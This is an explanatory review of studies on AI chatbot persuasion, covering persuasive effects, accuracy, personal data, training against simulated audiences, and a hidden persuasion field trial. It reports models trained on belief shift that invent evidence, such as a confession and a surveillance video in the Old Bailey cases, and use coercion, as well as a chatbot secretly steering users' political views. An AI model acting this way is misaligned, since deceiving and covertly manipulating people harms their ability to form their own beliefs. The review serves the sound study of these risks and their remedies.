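A version of GPT-4o with search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent did. But several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

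| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to Llama | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| Fine-tuning Llama on successful conversations | +0.26 pp | +4.89 pp |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 per cent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. One possible reason is that a chatbot runs out of solid evidence. If it has eight good facts about a railway and must supply 25, it may add weaker or invented ones.

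False claims might persuade people because they can be more striking than the truth, or they might be a by-product of making many claims and have no persuasive effect of their own. To test this, the researchers told the larger Llama to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

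Comparisons across all the conditions also suggest that false claims are a by-product and contribute little to persuasion. In the third experiment, conditions with one more accurate claim per conversation were about 0.31 points more persuasive, while those with one more inaccurate claim were only about 0.01 points more so. The gap was slightly larger in the second experiment, though chance could explain that one. On this evidence, an operator could remove false claims without losing much persuasion. But training that rewards only belief change does little to discourage false claims if they don't lower the score.

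### The best combination

To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be with every advantage, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of chatbot, instruction, training and personal data. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. To guard against the winner's curse, they made each prediction with a model fitted to other conversations, so a high result that arose by chance could not help get its own conversation selected.

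| | Average conversation | 500 predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Hackenburg and colleagues had put the last figure at 29.7 per cent in a July 2025 preprint. The 15.9-point estimate is based on only 500 conversations, so its margin of error is at least 1.3 points either way.

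The extra claims could explain most of the advantage. At 0.30 points each, 16.9 more claims would add 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points. Multiplying the averages gives nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive chatbot, compared with about one in an ordinary conversation. These inaccurate claims may have done little to persuade people.

### Conversation as feedback from one person

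Each reply in a conversation gives the chatbot information about what the person believes and why. If this feedback is useful, a conversation should persuade people more than a fixed message. In the British experiments, conversations persuaded people more than 200-word messages did, by 2.94 points (41 per cent) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52 per cent) for GPT-4.5.

The American experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no such advantage. In May 2024, 1,862 people took part in a study on immigration and 1,819 in one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

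- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the person's survey answers;
- a six-turn argument;
- a six-turn motivational interview, which asks questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change.

Most of these shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The six-turn argument moved opinion about as much as the single messages, and the interview was often the least effective.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The American experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points or more. If a single message had an effect of 3 points there and conversation was 41 per cent more effective, as with GPT-4o in Britain, the difference would be 1.2 points, which those experiments could easily have missed. They are evidence against conversation having a 3-point advantage, as it did in Britain.

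The experiments also kept the content of the arguments nearly constant. When the American researchers reduced each text to a one-sentence summary, the summaries were similar across the four formats. The experiments therefore mainly tested whether interaction itself persuades. The British conversations also had room for much more evidence than the messages. If people are persuaded mainly by information, as Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest with human persuaders suggested, a long conversation should persuade more than a short message even if the chatbot barely adapts to the listener.

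Listening-first approaches did poorly in both countries. Motivational interviewing introduced no new arguments, and deep canvassing introduced them late. Both rely heavily on a person's replies but give little information, so feedback within a conversation may be most useful for choosing which information to give. These methods could still work for human persuaders, who may seem more sincere when they listen.

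*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between interactive and one-shot persuasion, but it had only four interactive results to compare with eight one-shot ones. The results also came from separate studies, which may have differed in much more than format, so the finding does little to settle whether either format is more persuasive.

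### One month later

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, 36 per cent remained for conversations on ten selected issues and 42 per cent for conversations on a much broader set.

The researchers had also followed up with people who read the 200-word message. The table compares the two formats on the same ten issues, among people who answered both surveys.

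| | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp | 36% |
| Message by GPT-4o | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp | 50% |

Conversation's advantage over the message had almost disappeared. The margins of error on the later effects are about 1.0 point for conversation and 1.5 for the message, so a lasting advantage of about a point is still possible. The drop in the advantage was larger than chance would readily explain.

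The reward model learned to predict opinions measured immediately after a conversation. If part of the immediate change in opinion comes from facts that people soon forget, training on these measurements may favour replies that make a strong first impression over replies with a lasting effect. An operator who cares about opinions a month later could train on answers collected then. But the average effect would be less than half as large, and individual answers would probably vary at least as much, so the operator would need several times as many conversations to learn equally well. The experiments did not measure whether the gain from using the reward model lasted.

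### Personal data

A chatbot can also receive information about a person before the conversation starts, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested in three experiments. In the first, some chatbots received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers also fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information and details such as age, education and political party. The second and third experiments included a reward model that could use all of this information to choose replies.

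Personal data added 0.43 points on average (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), about 5 per cent of the 8.5-point effect without it. No method added as much as 1 point in any experiment. The largest gains, of about 0.9 points, came when the reward model used personal data to choose among the Llama models' replies.

Earlier studies of microtargeting, or tailoring political messages to individuals, had produced conflicting results. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Matz and co-authors found in 2024, across four studies with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit people's preferences were significantly more influential than general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* cites a study by Hackenburg and Margetts that found little benefit from tailoring messages with a language model. The paper's own tailored messages did no better than general ones.

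A gain of 0.43 points is compatible with the American finding, because the American experiments were large enough to rule out a strong effect of tailoring but not a weak one. An experiment that can reliably detect a difference of 2 points would need about (2/0.43)² ≈ 22 times as many participants to detect a difference of 0.43 points.

A 2025 study by Salvi and co-authors, with 900 participants, found that the odds of persuasion were 81 per cent higher for GPT-4 with personal data than for human persuaders without it. Dalmiere and colleagues cite this figure as the effect of personal data, but it also includes any difference between GPT-4 and the humans, so it cannot show how much the data contributed.

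Personal data can help a chatbot persuade only if different arguments work on different people. The British result suggests that people differ little in which arguments persuade them, at least across the characteristics the researchers recorded.

A second explanation is that conversation makes much of the personal data redundant. A resident who opposes the railway because of its cost will probably say so within a turn or two, whether or not the chatbot received her reasons in advance. Because the British comparison included only conversations, it measured what personal data adds to what people reveal as they talk. Its result could therefore be consistent with the finding by Velez, Liu and Clifford that arguments against a person's own stated reasons change attitudes more than other arguments do, since a chatbot can learn those reasons by asking.

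Collecting personal data seems hardly worthwhile for an operator who already has a chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to use facts, which requires no information about the listener, gained 2.29 points over the basic instruction, about five times the gain from personal data.

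## Training against simulated audiences

The 56,283 conversations behind the British reward model would cost about $100,000 in participants' time alone, at nine minutes each and $12 an hour. Reinforcement learning needs even more labels, because it keeps changing the chatbot, and labels for earlier replies are a poor guide to new ones.

A simulated audience removes most of this cost. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to sell products, win votes and attract likes from simulated people. The training and testing took about 75 hours of GPU time in total, plus paid access to the model that played the audience.

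Simulation also makes individual labels more informative. A developer can restart a simulated Maria and send her a different message or none, which is impossible with the real Maria.

### The belief-shift reward

In this invented exchange, a simulated resident states after each message how likely it is that the rail line will benefit the city.

| Turn | Chatbot's message | Belief afterwards | Change |
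|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 | |
| 1 | The line will take 9,000 cars a day off Station Road | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | An independent audit guarantees that fares will never rise | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| 3 | The audit again, in other words | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The belief-shift reward is the final belief minus the initial one, or 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. A common training method runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. If the average reward is 0.10, this conversation is above average, so training makes all three of its messages more likely, including the repetition that lowered the resident's belief. Scoring each turn separately would give the credit to the second message. The audit does not exist, but that does not affect the reward under either method.

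### Two designs for a persuader

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) scored each turn separately. After every message, the software asked the listener how far it agreed with the claim and with its opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both. Each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the agreement score was 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite)/8. The reward was any rise in this score divided by the distance to full agreement before the message, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 earned 0.5, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 earned only 0.14.

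ToMAP adds two steps before each reply. The persuader lists three likely objections to its claim, and a small separate program estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener holds each one. The table shows how much different persuaders raised agreement over three turns, in percentage points, averaged across three sets of debate topics.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 listener (used in training) | Llama 3.1 listener | Phi-4 listener |
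|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Small Qwen, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Small Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Small Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Small Llama, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Small Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |

The small models had only 3 billion parameters, but after training both beat GPT-4o on average. The gains did not always extend to listeners that were not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the small Qwen model worse at persuading Phi-4, one such listener, and ToMAP only made it about as persuasive to Phi-4 as it had been before training. The small Llama model improved with all three listeners.

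ToMAP worked because it estimated the strength of each objection. The small Qwen gained 11.9 points on its training listener when given only the list of objections, less than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It gained 19.4 points when given the listener's true attitudes, almost the same as with the estimates. Giving this information to an untrained model did not help, so the model had to learn how to use it. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added less than a point on average, about as little as it had with human listeners in the British experiments.

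*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose residents see a 30 per cent chance that the line will pay for itself, and will support it only if the chance is at least 50 per cent. The city commissions a study whose method always gives a favourable verdict if the line will pay for itself, and gives one three times in seven if it won't. The chance of a favourable verdict is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Residents who know the method and hear a favourable verdict then see a 0.3/0.6 = 50 per cent chance that the line will pay for itself, just enough to support it. The city wins them over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if the study always revealed the truth.

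The residents' average belief is unchanged, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. Selecting information cannot raise the average belief of rational listeners who start with accurate beliefs and understand how the information was selected. A persuader that consistently earns a large reward for shifting beliefs must therefore be exploiting listeners who don't meet at least one of these conditions.

Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama to persuade a larger Llama, and measured the change in the listener's support on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds, the average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen, neither of which was a listener in training. The choice of listener affected the gain far more than training did. Even the untrained model moved Mistral about six times as far as it moved Llama, so an operator's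 estimate of the model's persuasiveness would depend heavily on which of the two they tested it on.

Both studies had people check the simulated listeners, but neither tested persuasion on people. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and guess the listener's final attitude on a five-point scale. Their guesses matched the listener's own report 78 per cent of the time. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and found that the listener's changes of view were reasonable in direction and size. These checks show that the simulated listeners behaved coherently, but the arguments that convince them may not be the ones that convince people.

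### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou's models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, explained their thoughts and chose one. Some of them were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

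El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first fine-tuned them on the texts that the majority preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained them to predict what each listener had written about the texts. Both methods used the audience's choices instead of a reward for shifting beliefs.

The paper's summary reports that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. When simulated voters chose between the Llama model's speeches from before and after training, the later speeches' vote share was 4.9 percentage points above an even split. That model's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent. The training that increased the Qwen model's disinformation by 22.3 per cent raised its vote share by 2.4 points.

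The relative increases also make small changes look large. The next table gives the share of texts containing disinformation before and after training with text feedback. El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town.

| Task and model | Audience | Gain over untrained model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
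|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, Llama | Biographies | 4.9 pp | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | Biographies | 3.0 pp | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | Demographics | 7.1 pp | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | Demographics | 4.9 pp | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Social media, Llama | Biographies | 2.4 pp | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | Biographies | 7.5 pp | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | Demographics | 5.8 pp | 5.9% | 5.7% |
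| Social media, Qwen | Demographics | 5.7 pp | 2.7% | 4.8% |

Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. Fine-tuning Qwen only on the texts the demographic audience preferred also reduced its disinformation, by about 12 per cent in both elections and social media. Averaged across both models and methods, election disinformation did not change with that audience. Populist language in speeches and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose on average with both audiences. Training for popularity can therefore increase falsehood, depending on the model, the task and the audience.

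The measure of disinformation was also narrow. A text counted as disinformation if it contained a number absent from the source, so the measure would include correct figures from elsewhere and miss false statements without numbers.

El and Zou ran one test with people, using sales pitches written by the Llama model. Participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent win rate with simulated customers. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but the choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. If choices about the same pair correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure), the margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 7, and the result would be compatible with no preference.

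Even if the preference is real, we can learn little from it about deception. Only 2.6 per cent of this model's pitches contained misrepresentation after training, up from 2.3 per cent before, so people must have preferred most of the winning pitches for other reasons. Nobody tested the political speeches or the news posts on people.

### Counting inventions in court

False claims in an open debate are hard to count because someone has to check each one against outside sources. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by using trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and was allowed to argue only from this list, so any witness, document or object not on it was an invention.

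The prosecutor was a Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, who stated a probability of guilt after each turn. A neutral juror began at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward was the belief shift plus a small bonus for the correct format. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100.

Over 100 training steps, the average belief shift with the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. This juror's belief in guilt started at 0.1, so a shift of 0.86 brought the average to 0.96, which is near certainty. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Almost every case presented to the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73 per cent of the smaller model's cases presented to the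 neutral juror.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The instructions told the trained prosecutor to be honest, but when the juror remained doubtful after the first turn, the prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. The video must have been invented, because the court records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

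The juror had little chance of resisting this, because it had been told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A human juror might have doubted that a Victorian pub had a camera. Training can increase fabrication when the listener trusts every factual claim, but it would probably reward lying less if the listener were a suspicious person.

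Without further training, the models also invented more outside the courtroom, when selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The larger model's number of inventions more than doubled. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern in tests.

A language model counted the inventions and identified other illegitimate tactics. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95 per cent of them. However, those conversations came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for such tactics, not from the models trained on belief shift alone, which invented the most.

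### Deception or failure to notice

When a model invents a confession, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model can identify the confession as false, and hallucination if it fails to detect that the confession is missing from the evidence. To distinguish the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training, then asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. They asked some questions outside the trial and others in the middle of it, as if the judge had interrupted.

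The models recognised some of their inventions as false and accepted others as true. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But when given the same claims, the more heavily trained models accepted more of them as true. All the models made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor. Since the same model can recognise a claim as false in one setting and accept it in another, there is no fixed split between deception and failure to notice.

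If a model recognises a claim as false when asked, that also doesn't prove it considered the claim's falseness while writing it. The distinction matters to an operator mainly because the two faults seem to call for different remedies.

### Which remedies worked

Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, but the models' use of illegitimate tactics barely changed. Failure to notice that evidence was false therefore probably does not explain why the models invented it.

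The other three remedies dealt with the tactics directly. The first listed 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics in the instructions. The second fine-tuned the model, before reinforcement learning, on 614 conversations free of forbidden tactics. The third subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic used.

| Remedy | When measured | Fall in forbidden tactics, smaller model | Fall in forbidden tactics, larger model |
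|---|---|---|---|
| List of tactics | Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 14% |
| List and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19% | 27% |
| List and clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | 45% | 16% |
| List and penalty | After 200 steps | 57% | 55% |
| List, clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini, and penalty | After 200 steps | 72% | 61% |

The list and the examples stopped working once the models were trained for belief shift alone. The models correctly identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments. The penalty kept working because it changed what training rewarded.

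It also made the models less persuasive than they could have been. With the list and the penalty, belief shift rose by 27 per cent for the smaller model and 26 per cent for the larger. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised these gains to 31 and 49 per cent. Training on belief shift alone, without the list, had raised it by 76 and 132 per cent. Combining all three remedies gave the best balance, about as good as that of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar with a different model as the juror.

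The penalty reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what probability to report, more than it reduced falsehood. This may be partly because the formula penalises each type of tactic once, however often it is used. Inventing six witnesses incurs the same 0.3 penalty as inventing one. If an invention raises the juror's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the prosecutor still gains 0.1 after the penalty. Penalising every false claim would mean that repeated lies no longer went unpenalised, but it would depend more heavily on the accuracy of the model that counts them.

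### Why rewarding belief change could breed falsehood

The case for expecting falsehood from a belief-shift reward rests on five premises.

1. The reward depends on what the listener believes, whether or not it is true.
2. The chatbot can produce false claims as easily as true ones.
3. The listener cannot check the claims, or does not.
4. Some false claims change belief more than the true material still available.
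5. Training comes across such claims often enough to reinforce them.

The first premise is true by definition unless the developer adds a penalty. Language models plainly satisfy the second. In the Old Bailey cases, the juror's instructions guaranteed the third premise. The fifth was also easy to meet, because the untrained prosecutors already invented about one claim per case.

The fourth is the most doubtful, because training would not particularly favour lies if sound arguments earned as much reward. Across 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, Wei and colleagues compared the juror's final belief when the prosecutor did and did not use a given tactic, controlling for differences between cases, models and instructions. False information, misrepresentation and coercion had some of the strongest links to a large shift in belief, but logical argument also did well.

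A fixed set of evidence gives the prosecutor a reason to invent more. A prosecutor with 12 real items can use up the good ones in the first turn, and after that only invented evidence adds anything new. The stubborn juror also demanded "overwhelming" proof, which the real evidence often could not supply. A campaign with plenty of true arguments and an audience willing to listen would have less reason to invent claims.

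Listeners may also be harder to mislead than to correct. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether persuasive messages could make language models change their answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. After three misleading messages, GPT-4o abandoned 51 per cent of its correct answers. After three messages arguing for the truth, it corrected 85 per cent of its wrong ones. Training against a simulated listener like this would still reward many misleading messages, but it would reward truthful ones more often.

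The evidence for the fourth premise is even weaker with people, because inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing to persuasion in the British experiments. The argument therefore explains the courtroom results well, but it does not settle whether a chatbot trained on human beliefs would learn to lie as much.

### Do simulated listeners respond like people?

Language models can predict many experimental results. El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and others in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested predictions of 276 economics field experiments and found them 78 per cent accurate, but less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment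 Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated participants in foreign-policy experiments got the direction of effects right but could misjudge their size. They recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people.

Optimising messages is harder than predicting the results of a varied collection of experiments. Suppose the effects in such a collection have a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects then leaves a typical error of 5 × √(1 − 0.85²), or 2.6 points. The effects of campaign advertisements in 2020 differed by about half a point. Errors of 2.6 points would hide the differences the operator wanted to detect, unless the errors were nearly the same for every advertisement.

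Simulated audiences look much less accurate in studies of individual messages. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. Each pair had one successful reply and one unsuccessful one, and eight language models judged each reply as if they were the poster. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which El and Zou used to simulate their entire audience, was the least accurate.

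The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so testing on several models gives less protection than it seems to. People were more persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The human labels are imperfect because a person may change their mind without marking the reply, so even a perfect simulation would not match every label.

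Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated belief changes with real ones in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 British participants state their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's demographics, personality scores and initial views.

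For five of the six models, the simulated final views showed no clear bias on average. But these views changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts. When the models also had to predict the participants' initial views, all six produced final views that differed systematically from the real ones. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference, which casts doubt on the common practice of using such descriptions to create a varied audience.

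The most important result for an optimiser is that the models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were unrelated to the matched people's rankings, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed widely, so nobody could have predicted their rankings well, but the models mostly ranked the same comments highly whichever person they simulated. In the earlier example of choosing among 12 drafts, replacing the reward model's correlation of 0.5 with one of 0.02 would cut the expected gain from 0.8 points to 0.03.

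*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the general lesson in its title. A simulated audience can match a population's average opinion and still mislead an optimiser about which message works better.

El and Zou's human check is compatible with the findings above, although it seems to contradict them. Chen, Chen and Li found that people and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. Training against a simulated audience could teach broad habits like these, which also work on people, but not the finer judgements on which people and models differ.

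### Building better listeners

Most simulated listeners are language models prompted to play a person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* instead describes a listener that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. Its belief changes scored 81 for similarity to those of humans, compared with 64 for ordinary language models and 80 for a human reference.

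People do not always follow the rules of probability, however. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, who turned the Old Bailey records into persuasion games, gave listeners equations for several known biases. In one of them,

new belief = c × old belief + (1 − c) × the belief that the evidence justifies,

where c measures reluctance to change. If a resident starts at 0.3, the evidence justifies 0.6, and c is 0.5, she ends at 0.45. In another, the listener gives too much or too little weight to the evidence or to their earlier belief.

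Small models trained against a mixture of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained only against rational ones. The advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini, whose responses were not set by an equation. Training against varied listeners may therefore stop a model from specialising in one listener's weaknesses, as the small Qwen model seems to have done before it was paired with Phi-4. GPT-5-mini is also a simulated listener, however, so this result does not show that the advantage would hold with people.

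### What a human replication would have to show

Testing whether these results hold for people would take at least four randomly assigned groups. One would talk with the untrained chatbot, one with the version trained on belief shift, and one with the version trained with a penalty for falsehood. The fourth would chat about a neutral topic. Participants would have to be free to look things up, since the main weakness of the simulations is that the listeners cannot check anything.

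Comparing the untrained and trained chatbots would show how much of the simulated gain carries over to real people. If answers vary as much as in the British experiments (an SD of about 15 points), detecting a 2-point difference would take about 880 people per group, and a 1-point difference about 3,500. Samples of this size are affordable for a final check but far too expensive to repeat at every training step.

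Comparing the two trained versions would test the argument about falsehood. If the penalised chatbot persuaded people just as well, the false claims would mostly be a way of exploiting gullible simulated listeners, and an operator could remove them without making the chatbot less persuasive. If it persuaded people less, the researchers would still need to check whether the missing false claims were the reason, because the penalty also suppresses coercion and may make the chatbot generally more cautious. They could randomly remove false claims from some of the unpenalised chatbot's replies before people saw them, then survey everyone again a few weeks later. After the last survey, they would need to correct the false claims for every participant who had seen one.

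## Why large effects in experiments shrink in ordinary use

Chatbots also persuade real people, at least when researchers pay those people to talk to them. The strongest evidence comes from the 2026 contest with human persuaders, in which Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In ordinary use, people don't have to listen, and in a field experiment later that year, eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one paid conversation.

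### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In most of the contest, participants discussed a British policy by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

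| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI systems also raised more money than the canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

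The AI's advantage in changing attitudes came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

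The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The restricted AI kept people talking for 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it still wrote more words per conversation (about 350, versus 280). If both had written the same number of words, the AI might have done slightly worse than the debaters.

An unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Participants read this text in a session that paid about £12 an hour, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear whether people would hold such long, information-dense conversations voluntarily.

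### Exposure, acceptance and persistence

Acceptance is the average change of opinion among the people a message reaches. As in the first rail example, the effect on the whole population is roughly

exposure × acceptance × persistence.

Suppose the city's chatbot raises support for the rail line by 12 points among residents who discuss it with the chatbot, but only 5 per cent of residents do so, and 40 per cent of the change lasts until the vote. Average support among all residents is then 0.05 × 12 × 0.4 = 0.24 points higher at the vote. Training that made the chatbot a third more persuasive would raise this to 0.32 points, while doubling the number of residents who discuss the rail line with it would raise it to 0.48.

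The product is approximate because the people who receive a message are rarely typical. If the 5 per cent who chose to discuss the railway were mostly enthusiasts whose support could not rise much further, acceptance might be 3 points instead of 12, and the population effect would be 0.06 points. Doubling exposure could also reach people who are easier or harder to persuade than the first group.

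Exposure is often the factor that can increase the most. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks to become familiar with it, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

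In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

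The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of changing people's beliefs. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation.

| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Plausible range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
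| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Plausible range of that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 pp | 16.9 to 24.9 pp |

The hidden effect was statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction, so it may have been zero. It was clearly much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. To increase exposure, the researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

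People in the stealth group averaged 65 conversations each, of which about 2.2 mentioned basic income. If those mentions had been spread at random, only about 11 per cent of people would have had none, but 40 per cent never encountered the campaign. Light use alone does not explain the difference. Some people often talk to a chatbot about money and work, while others hardly ever do, so a hidden campaign keeps reaching the same people.

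### Correcting for exposure

The average of 0.034 SD includes people who never received an argument. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60 because some mentions of basic income did not clearly argue that side, and because the chatbot occasionally did so in the other groups too. If the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the whole average effect came from about half the group. The effect on that half was therefore

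0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

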